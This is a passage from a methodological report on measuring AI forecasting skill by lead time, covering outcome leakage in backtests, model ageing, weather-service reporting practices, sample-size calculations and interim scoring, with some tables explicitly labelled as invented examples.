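| Five cutoffs, on days 0, 25, 50, 75 and 99, averaged | 0.153 |

Published backtests use different lead times. Halawi and colleagues spread their retrieval dates over each question's life, so their average combines early forecasts with late ones. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reports an average of 38 days between forecast and resolution, and finds that the best models did significantly worse than experts from Metaculus.

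The effective lead time in Lu's test is less certain, because the paper's text puts the news cutoff at the day each question closed, while a table puts it at the day the question opened. For a question open for a month, the two cutoffs differ by a month of news. Lu collected the articles afterwards for 334 questions and on the opening day for another 130, and found no significant difference in the models' scores between the two groups. That is reassuring, but a sample of this size could easily miss a difference of 0.03.

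*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays 216 Polymarket questions using a fixed archive of Reddit posts, so later edits cannot leak in. The nominal cutoff is the day before each market closes. However, the archive ends on 31 January 2026 and most of the markets closed well after that, so the median gap between the effective cutoff and the close was 23 days. Letting models search the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best result was Qwen3-32B's, which went from 0.234 to 0.179.

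Ye and colleagues also tested two small models with cutoffs ranging from a quarter of the way through each market's life to its end. The scores barely changed, with one model's accuracy rising from 61.0% to 63.4% and the other's staying about the same. This is weak evidence that lead time makes no difference, because the archive has no posts from after January, so a later cutoff added little or no news for many markets.

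A further problem is that Ye and colleagues used the known outcomes to select markets. A language model graded how strongly the Reddit posts supported what later happened, and they kept only markets with strong evidence. A real forecaster can't skip questions where the evidence will turn out to be thin or misleading. Ye and colleagues also balanced the answers, so that 49% were Yes, compared with 17% of all resolved markets. Someone who always forecasts 17% would get a Brier score of 0.14 on the full set but 0.35 on the balanced one.

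### Estimating how much leakage improves a score

The usual way to check whether a model remembers outcomes is to compare its scores before and after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove that this comparison alone cannot measure leakage. A model may do better before the cutoff because it remembers outcomes or because it legitimately knows more about that period. Testing it on more questions does not help, because both causes can produce the same scores.

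Even a partial memory of the outcome can improve a model's score a lot. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. That drop is three-quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring.

Zhang and Stadie add outside information to separate memory of outcomes from ordinary knowledge. In one method, they look for a sudden change at the training cutoff, because background knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. In another, they compare the model with a second one that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in a similar way.

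They tested the methods by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on documents about 988 questions, which were identical except that one copy's documents included the outcomes. A single document about a question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth.

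The methods then detected one clear sign of leakage in a leading model, GPT-5.5. Its advantage over earlier GPT-5 models' live forecasts dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller drop of 0.034, which could be due to chance. Three other leading models showed no clear drop at their cutoffs.

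Leakage may still have affected the models despite those negative results. The tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, far larger than the 0.0047 gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. A drop at the cutoff is also a poor guide to the average effect. In the experiment with planted leaks, the drop was about twice the true average improvement.

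Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leaks in the explanations that models give. They split each explanation into claims and check when each claim first became public. They then estimate how much each claim moved the forecast by asking the model again with different claims missing. The table shows the share of total influence that came from claims nobody could have made on the supposed forecast date.

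| Questions and tools | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved before training cutoff, no search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Resolved before training cutoff, date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Resolved after training cutoff, no search | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Resolved after training cutoff, date-filtered search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The test covered 2,769 questions. The figures in the last row cannot come from remembered outcomes, so Zhang and colleagues attribute them to search results that got past the date filter. Another step, which removed leaked claims before the final forecast, reduced the shares to between 0.8% and 4.2% and worsened the Brier score on the older questions by at most 0.015.

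This method can detect only what a model puts into words. The test of the forgetting instruction showed that a remembered outcome can influence a forecast without appearing in the model's explanation. Claude's 1.0% therefore does not measure how much of its accuracy came from memory.

### An audit of cancer-trial forecasts

In a November study, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) examines four models' forecasts of whether 675 large cancer trials would finish or stop early. Fezzi scored how well the models ranked the trials by the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen completed trial a higher probability of finishing than a randomly chosen stopped one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

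One leak was the enrolment figure in the question, which came from the public registry. When a trial ends, its sponsor replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, even though the figure looks like part of the trial's design. A trial that stops early has usually enrolled fewer patients than planned. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment ranked the trials with a score of 0.755, compared with 0.455 for the planned number alone.

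The models also recognised many of the trials. Given a description with no title or registration number, they produced the exact eight-digit number for 43% to 69% of them. Fezzi then removed the enrolment figures and compared the 675 trials with 136 others whose registry status became final after GPT-5.5's training cutoff of 1 December 2025.

| Model | 675 earlier trials | 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
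| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The fall could be due to lost memory or to harder trials, since the later trials differed in kind. Fezzi tried to separate these explanations using Claude's later training cutoff of June 2026. If memory gave Claude its advantage over GPT-5.5, the advantage should be largest on trials that ended between the two models' cutoffs. It was 0.01 on those 93 trials and 0.24 on 43 trials that ended after both cutoffs. Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain why Claude was better, although both models could still have remembered many outcomes. The 0.24 figure is very uncertain because only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early.

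Even the later trials may have had short effective lead times. A registry entry can change long after the real event. Of the 136 trials, 27 had finished collecting their main data before 2024, so some outcomes could have been public before the models' training ended.

### Two claims to match human forecasters

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, September 2024) announced a bot that ran GPT-4o with a search tool. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot was on the right side of 50% for 87.7% of them, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, a difference of about one question. The bot's Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. A statistical correction improved it to 0.0934, but the crowd's forecasts received no such correction.

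The bot could read only articles from before a certain date, and GPT-4o's stated training cutoff was October 2023. The announcement does not give the lead times or a leakage rate. One of its example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* searched Google for that topic with a date limit of 1 October 2023, and the top result was a misdated page from after that date. Halawi tried the bot on different questions and could not reproduce the result. FutureSearch, which sells its own forecasts, argued in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* that public discussion of this and similar papers had been misleading. In the live Metaculus season that ended the same month, the Pros beat a team of the best bots, although that did not test this system.

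*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) made a better-supported claim. The system, from the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several searches independently. A supervising model then looks into their disagreements, and a final correction moves the forecast away from 50%. In a ForecastBench backtest, the system scored 0.108, which was 0.003 better than the superforecasters' score. The developers searched for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results.

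That rate is low, but the difference between the scores is also small. If a leaked answer removed the whole error on a question, leaks on about 3% of questions would account for the system's lead. The backtest is still reasonable evidence that the system was close to the superforecasters in accuracy, since they would be about equal without the 0.003 lead.

On 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, the system did slightly worse than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the price beat the price alone. In a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, the system scored 0.1002. The developers acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to distinguish its performance from the market's, and the test included no superforecasters. Two months later, superforecasters still led the best AI on ForecastBench's live ranking, and a different system matched them in July 2026.

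### When a model's knowledge is out of date

Leakage makes models look better than they are, but testing them long after their training cutoffs can make them score worse than newer versions would. Daily Oracle provided early evidence of this second effect. Over about four years of questions, models' accuracy fell by 21.5% on true/false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models news articles reduced the decline but did not remove it. But the earliest questions came from before the models' training cutoffs, so part of the decline probably occurred because the models could no longer rely on remembered answers.

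Zhang and Stadie avoided that problem by testing five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' stated cutoffs. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its accuracy with the human crowd's in each. Relative to the crowd, four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale. Remembered outcomes should not explain this difference, though the models' age may not explain all of it because the halves contain different questions.

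Search only partly makes up for an old training cutoff. Phan and colleagues admitted that their bot did poorly on recent events because it assumed Joe Biden was still running for president unless an article corrected it. A model with access to this morning's news can therefore have a short effective lead time and still interpret that news using a year-old picture of the world.

This ageing is easy to mistake for an effect of lead time. Suppose a model without search has a training cutoff of 1 January, and a researcher asks it for forecasts 30 days before each outcome. The effective lead time is 60 days for an outcome on 2 March and 365 days for an outcome on the following 1 January. The scores get worse even though the nominal lead time stays at 30 days.

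With search, the two effects can combine in ways that are harder to notice. The table gives invented Brier scores for one model.

| Time since training cutoff | 30-day lead time | 120-day lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 4 months | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The longer lead time adds 0.04 to the score in both rows. But in a tournament with a fixed end date, such as a FutureEval season, only the early questions can have long lead times. A bot that uses this model throughout would score 0.18 on 120-day questions, answered when the model's knowledge is one month old, and 0.16 on 30-day questions, answered when it is four months old. The difference of 0.02 is half the actual effect of lead time. If the organisers instead started with short questions and added long ones later, the scores would be 0.14 on the short questions and 0.20 on the long ones, and the difference of 0.06 would overstate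 the effect by 50%. ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid both errors, because each system makes its 7-day and one-year forecasts on the same day.

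## How to report forecasting skill by lead time

Collecting a system's 7-day and one-year forecasts on the same day is useful only if readers can see the two results separately. Most leaderboards instead publish an average, which depends on how many short-term and long-term questions the organisers asked.

### Averages that reverse a ranking

Suppose forecasters A and B answer the same questions. The table gives their Brier scores.

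| Forecaster | Short questions | Long questions | Average if 90% are short | Average if half are short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.076 | 0.140 |

B scores better on the first mix and A scores better on the second, although each one's forecasting skill is the same in both cases. The ranking reverses at the point where long questions make up a third of the set.

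If forecasters choose their own questions, the one with the better average score can be worse at every lead time.

| Forecaster | Short questions | Long questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.07 (20 questions) | 0.19 (80 questions) | 0.166 |
| D | 0.09 (80 questions) | 0.21 (20 questions) | 0.114 |

C is more accurate in both groups but has a much worse average because more of its questions were distant. Giving the two groups equal weight puts C ahead, at 0.13 against 0.15. An organiser who wants a single number should therefore choose the weights before seeing any results, and publish those weights.

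Rankings reverse with lead time in real forecasting too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both an AI weather model and a traditional physics-based one. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models' forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity. The physics model had smaller errors for the first four days, and the AI model did after that. The AI model made storms too weak at all stages, while the physics model tended to keep them strong for too long, an error that matters more later in the forecast.

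The size of an improvement can also depend on lead time. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model in November 2024, the error in its winter temperature forecasts for the northern hemisphere fell by 11% one day ahead but only 2% ten days ahead.

### How weather services report accuracy

Weather services have agreed rules for reporting skill by lead time. WMO (2023), the World Meteorological Organization's manual for forecasting centres, requires scores for probability forecasts at every 24-hour step to the end of the forecast range. Centres should also supply calibration tables, which a coordinating centre uses to calculate Brier skill scores relative to climatology, the historical frequency of each kind of weather. All centres must use the same climatology, so none can improve its skill score by picking a weaker reference. Some tables must give counts instead of percentages, so readers can work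 out the sample size.

The other common reference is persistence, which assumes that current conditions will continue. ECMWF calculates skill relative to persistence with the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. A forecast that reduces the average squared error by 36% reduces the root mean square error by only 20%, so reports need to state which error measure a skill score uses.

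A skill score can rise because the reference forecast got worse. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's forecasts for three to four weeks ahead have recently beaten persistence by a wide margin in winter. Persistence did badly in those winters, apparently because few weather patterns stayed in place for long. Publishing the reference's own score lets readers see when it has got worse.

ECMWF also reports the lead time at which skill falls below a threshold. For rain, one headline figure is the lead time at which the skill of its probability forecasts relative to climatology drops below 10%, which is about a week. An AI tournament could report that a system's skill relative to the base rate stays above 0.2 at lead times up to 60 days. This is easier to understand than a Brier score, but the threshold is arbitrary and a different one could change the ranking.

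### Fixed events and fixed distances

Economists distinguish between two ways of collecting forecasts. In a fixed-event series, a forecaster repeatedly predicts the same outcome, such as economic growth in 2027, so the lead time shrinks with each forecast. In a fixed-horizon series, the forecaster always looks the same distance ahead, such as one year, so the outcome changes each time.

A fixed-event series shows how well forecasters use news as it arrives. Prophet Arena, the Kalshi benchmark, produces this kind of series. A fixed-horizon series is better for measuring whether forecasters are improving, because the lead time stays constant from year to year. ForecastBench's dataset questions provide one at each of their eight lead times.

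ECMWF uses both designs. It tracks the error of its six-day forecasts over the years and measures how much its forecast for a given date changes from one day to the next. Smaller changes make forecasts easier to plan around, but they are not evidence of accuracy, since the forecasts of someone who ignored all new information would not change at all.

### Simple models as references for ten and 25 years

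Market prices are rarely available for comparison at lead times of a decade or more, but a simple statistical model can serve as the reference. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested such models on ten economic variables, including growth, inflation and interest rates, and found that some were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years.

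An earlier version, Lunsford and West (2024), gives the details and extends the test to 50 years. The data cover up to 18 countries and roughly 150 years. The researchers started with the first 48 years of each series, had each model predict the average value over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward one year and repeated this. Each prediction was a range that should contain the result 68% of the time.

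Two of the simplest models did well on different kinds of variable. In an autoregressive model, a variable such as growth drifts back towards its long-run average, with a fixed share of this year's gap carrying over to the next. A random walk uses the current value as its central forecast, which suits interest rates and other variables that can stay high or low for decades. The table shows how often the forecast ranges contained the result in the median data series, with figures for the middle half of the series in brackets.

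| Years ahead | Autoregressive model, variables that return to an average | Random walk, variables that drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% (61–80%) | 70% (58–77%) |
| 25 | 66% (53–78%) | 72% (39–84%) |
| 50 | 54% (28–80%) | 78% (44–89%) |

The medians at 25 years are close to 68%, but the spread is wide, so the ranges were badly wrong for some countries and variables. Lunsford and West don't consider any model well calibrated at 50 years.

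A reference based on the wrong model can be far too easy to beat. When Lunsford and West applied the random walk to variables that return to an average, its ten-year ranges contained the result 95% of the time, but only because they were so wide, typically more than six times as wide as those of a model that treats each year as unrelated to the last. To penalise wide ranges, they used a score, where lower is better, that adds the width of the range to 6.25 times the distance by which the result missed it. If the range is 1% to 3% and growth turns out to be 3.4%, the score is 2 + 6.25 × 0.4, or 4.5. A range of 0.5% to 3.5% would have contained the result and scored 3.

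These models can also be used to estimate probabilities for yes/no questions. Suppose the question is whether growth will average more than 2% a year over the next decade, and the model's forecast is a bell curve centred on 1.5% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The chance of exceeding 2% is then about 20%. An AI system or a panel of experts has shown skill only if its probabilities are more accurate than the model's over many such questions.

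The study is a backtest that used the latest revised data instead of the figures available at the time, so the models may have had slightly better information than a real forecaster would have had. The method also works only for quantities with a long record. For a question such as whether two countries will sign a peace treaty within ten years, the best available reference is usually a base rate.

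### A reporting table

The table below applies these practices to a hypothetical AI system. Its training data ends on 1 January 2027, it starts forecasting on 1 March 2027, and the organisers report its results on 1 March 2028. Every question has a market price.

| Invented results | 1–7 days | 8–30 days | 31–90 days | 91–365 days | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions scored | 1,900 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 450 | 0 |
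| Independent events | 1,150 | 980 | 520 | 140 | 0 |
| Share still unresolved | 1% | 5% | 17% | 62% | 100% |
| Median lead time | 4 days | 19 days | 59 days | 171 days | – |
| Median effective lead time | 6 days | 21 days | 61 days | 173 days | – |
| Median model age | 8 months | 8 months | 7 months | 5 months | – |
| Brier score | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.131 | 0.152 | – |
| Skill against the base rate | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.13 | – |
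| Skill against the price at the same moment | −0.20 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | – |
| System's error minus the price's error (95% interval) | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.020) | 0.003 (−0.006 to 0.012) | −0.003 (−0.016 to 0.010) | −0.008 (−0.033 to 0.017) | – |
| Calibration slope (95% interval) | 1.15 (1.04 to 1.26) | 1.03 (0.91 to 1.15) | 0.91 (0.75 to 1.07) | 0.78 (0.46 to 1.10) | – |

The system is clearly worse than the market in the final week. At longer lead times, the data don't show whether it is better or worse. A single average would give the system a Brier score of 0.099 and the market 0.095, which would suggest a small deficit at every lead time. Only 8% of the forecasts in that average have lead times over 90 days.

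The organisers sort forecasts by the time left until each question's deadline, which everyone knows in advance. Sorting by the day the event happened would put too many Yes outcomes in the columns for short lead times. They also wait until the deadline to score each question, which avoids the bias from early resolution. The share of questions counted as unresolved therefore includes some whose answers are already known.

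Each column needs its own base rate, taken from earlier questions of the same kind and length. Suppose half of the questions about the government with a 0.1% daily risk of falling cover a week and half cover a year. The true chances are 0.7% and 30.6%. A forecaster who knows only these two numbers has an expected score of 0.110, while a reference that always uses the overall average, 15.7%, has an expected score of 0.132. The forecaster would have a skill score of 0.17 from accounting for question length alone.

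The market price is taken when the forecast is made, not at an earlier freeze date. A careful report would also compare the forecast with a price corrected for its usual long-range bias.

Effective lead time matters most in the first column. The invented system's news archive is two days behind, which turns a four-day forecast into a six-day one but makes little difference at 171 days. The notes under the table should also list any exclusions, such as Prophet Arena's removal of the last three hours.

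The 91–365 day column has the lowest model age because only the earliest of those forecasts have come due, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Haiden and colleagues report that as AI weather models age, their lead over physics-based models tends to shrink unless developers retrain them on recent data.

The calibration slope has the same meaning as for market prices. The system's short-range forecasts, with a slope of 1.15, are too close to 50%. Its long-range forecasts, with a slope of 0.78, appear to be too extreme, although the interval for that slope includes 1.

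### How many questions each column needs

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the most efficient test subtracts one squared error from the other on each question and averages the differences. The number of questions it needs is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, and d is the true gap between the two Brier scores. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a gap of size d four times out of five. If s is 0.15, the requirements are as follows.

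| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed in each column |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | about 1,760 |
| 0.005 | about 7,060 |

Halving the gap between two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were 0.0047 apart on ForecastBench's market questions, and confirming a lead of that size would take about 8,000 questions that both had answered.

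Results from Li and colleagues fit this calculation. On about 1,500 Polymarket questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, and the 95% interval excluded zero. Three other comparisons between Claude models found gaps of 0.003 or 0.004, which could be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a test with this many questions would detect a true gap of 0.009 about 64% of the time and one of 0.004 less than a fifth of the time. The three inconclusive results are therefore weak evidence that the models were equally good.

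The 0.15 figure is an assumption, and the actual value depends on how similar the forecasters are. Li and colleagues' published figures imply roughly 0.17 for a typical pair of models, which raises the number of questions needed to detect a gap of 0.01 to about 2,300. If the two models had answered different questions, each would have needed about 6,300.

### Why repeated forecasts add little evidence

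The formula assumes that every question provides separate evidence, but forecasts of the same event on different days share one outcome. Suppose two systems forecast the same 200 events on ten different days each. The formula treats these as 2,000 separate comparisons, which seems enough to detect a gap of 0.01. If the mayor of Port Ellery unexpectedly loses, though, the system that was more confident of a win will probably do worse on all ten days, so that one upset counts ten times.

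The effective number of comparisons is approximately

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where N is the total number of comparisons, m is the number per event, and r is the correlation between differences on the same event. If r is 0.8, the 2,000 comparisons are worth about 244, barely more than the number of events.

Related questions cause the same problem even if a system answers each one only once. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes/no markets, an average of 53 per event. Yang and colleagues average the scores within each event before averaging across events. Treating all the markets as unrelated could make the intervals up to seven times too narrow.

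Forecasts for overlapping periods are also partly tested on the same data. Lunsford and West had 93 ten-year growth forecasts for each country, but a forecast for 1919 to 1928 shares nine years with one for 1920 to 1929. At most ten of the 93 periods don't overlap with each other. That number falls to four for 25-year forecasts and two for 50-year forecasts. The researchers therefore tested 68% ranges instead of 95% ones, because results outside a 95% range are too rare to count in such a small sample.

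The solution is to calculate intervals by resampling whole events. The analyst draws events at random, with replacement, keeping all the forecasts on each event together, and then recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the range of scores gives the interval. The WMO describes a similar method that draws blocks of three days, because weather errors on neighbouring days are related, especially at longer lead times.

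Adjusting for repeated trades in the same market can change a conclusion. Le estimated that large political trades on Polymarket were further from perfect calibration than small ones, with a difference in slope of 0.28 and an interval of 0.03 to 0.54. With the adjustment for repeated trades, the interval widened to −0.31 to 1.12, which includes zero.

Separate events can share a cause. Fifty questions about tariffs on different countries may all depend on one court ruling. Deciding how many independent events the questions represent takes judgement, so organisers should publish how they grouped the questions.

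### What the extra detail costs

Reporting by lead time leaves fewer questions in each group. With five lead-time columns, detecting a gap of 0.01 in each takes about 8,800 independent questions in total, or about 1,760 per column. FutureEval's Pros and bots had 99 questions in common in spring 2026. At that rate, with three seasons a year, collecting enough questions for one column would take about six years.

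Long lead times also delay the results. ForecastBench releases 250 dataset questions every two weeks, so reaching 1,760 takes eight rounds. The one-year forecasts from the eighth round come due about 15 months after the first round begins. Many of the questions use the same data series, so more questions would be needed and the wait would be longer. By then, developers may have replaced the model.

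More columns also mean more chances of a false alarm. If two forecasters are equally good, five independent tests with a 5% error rate have a 23% chance of finding at least one spurious difference. A simple correction is to use a 1% error rate in each column, but detecting a gap of 0.01 then takes about 2,630 questions instead of about 1,760. Alternatively, the organisers can name one lead time in advance as the main test and treat the others as exploratory.

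These drawbacks are a reason to use fewer columns, each covering a wider range of lead times, but not to return to a single average. A wide interval at long lead times shows that forecasting skill there is not yet known, while an average dominated by short-lead questions suggests an answer that the data doesn't support.

### Ways to learn more from fewer forecasts

The easiest improvement is to have every forecaster answer the same questions at the same time, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The comparison then covers only the questions that everyone answered, which may not be typical. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to 1,152 of the 1,502 later questions, so comparisons with it leave out about a quarter of them. If the missing questions were unusually hard for that model, the results overstate its skill.

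A smoothed curve uses all the columns at once. It assumes that skill changes gradually with lead time, so that results at 30 days are evidence about results at 60 days. In the invented table, only the first column shows a clear difference from the market on its own. But a straight line fitted to all four differences, with lead time on a logarithmic scale, falls by 0.012 for every tenfold increase in lead time (95% interval 0.001 to 0.023). That is fairly good evidence that the system does better relative to the market as lead time grows.

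A chart should stop at the longest lead time with scored forecasts. Extending the line to two years would put the system 0.016 ahead of the market, although no forecast that long has come due. A different curve could fit the same four points and give a different result, as happened with niplav's estimates of when forecasts become useless.

If organisers check a leaderboard every night, they can announce a result on whichever night it looks best. Even ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. Organisers can prevent this by announcing the reporting dates in advance and keeping to them, as long as they also fix the questions, columns and exclusions beforehand, although this doesn't shorten the wait for results.

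Weather services shorten the wait for long-range results with re-forecasts, in which they run the current model on past dates. ECMWF uses re-forecasts to track skill at three weeks because live results at that range are too noisy. This method relies on the past test resembling live use. Skill in ECMWF's re-forecasts jumped in 2020 and 2021 mainly because the centre had switched to better data on past starting conditions. The equivalent for language models is a backtest, which carries a risk of leakage.

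Interim scoring gives faster results without backtesting. Organisers compare each forecast with a later one, such as the market price six months on, instead of waiting a year for the outcome. If the later forecast, q, is well calibrated and uses everything the original forecaster knew, organisers can score the earlier forecast, p, by (p − q)² alone, because the rest of its expected final score, q(1 − q), is the same for every forecaster.

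Suppose one system says 20% and another says 40%, and six months later the market price is 60%. Their interim scores are 0.16 and 0.04, a gap of 0.12. Their expected final scores at that price are 0.40 and 0.28, also a gap of 0.12. The actual final gap will be 0.28 in favour of the second system if the event happens, or 0.12 in favour of the first if it doesn't, so interim scores are less noisy as well as available sooner.

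The reliability of interim scoring depends on the quality of the later forecast. If that forecast is biased, interim scoring rewards forecasters who share the bias. ForecastBench's original rule for open market questions had this weakness. Prices from markets with many months left to run are therefore a poor choice. A later forecast from a separate panel of superforecasters would be safer, though more expensive, and the panel should not see the entrants' forecasts.

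Organisers can check the method on questions that have since resolved by comparing the interim and final rankings at each lead time. Until they have done this for one-year questions, they should report interim scores in a separate row of the table and replace them with final scores once the questions resolve.
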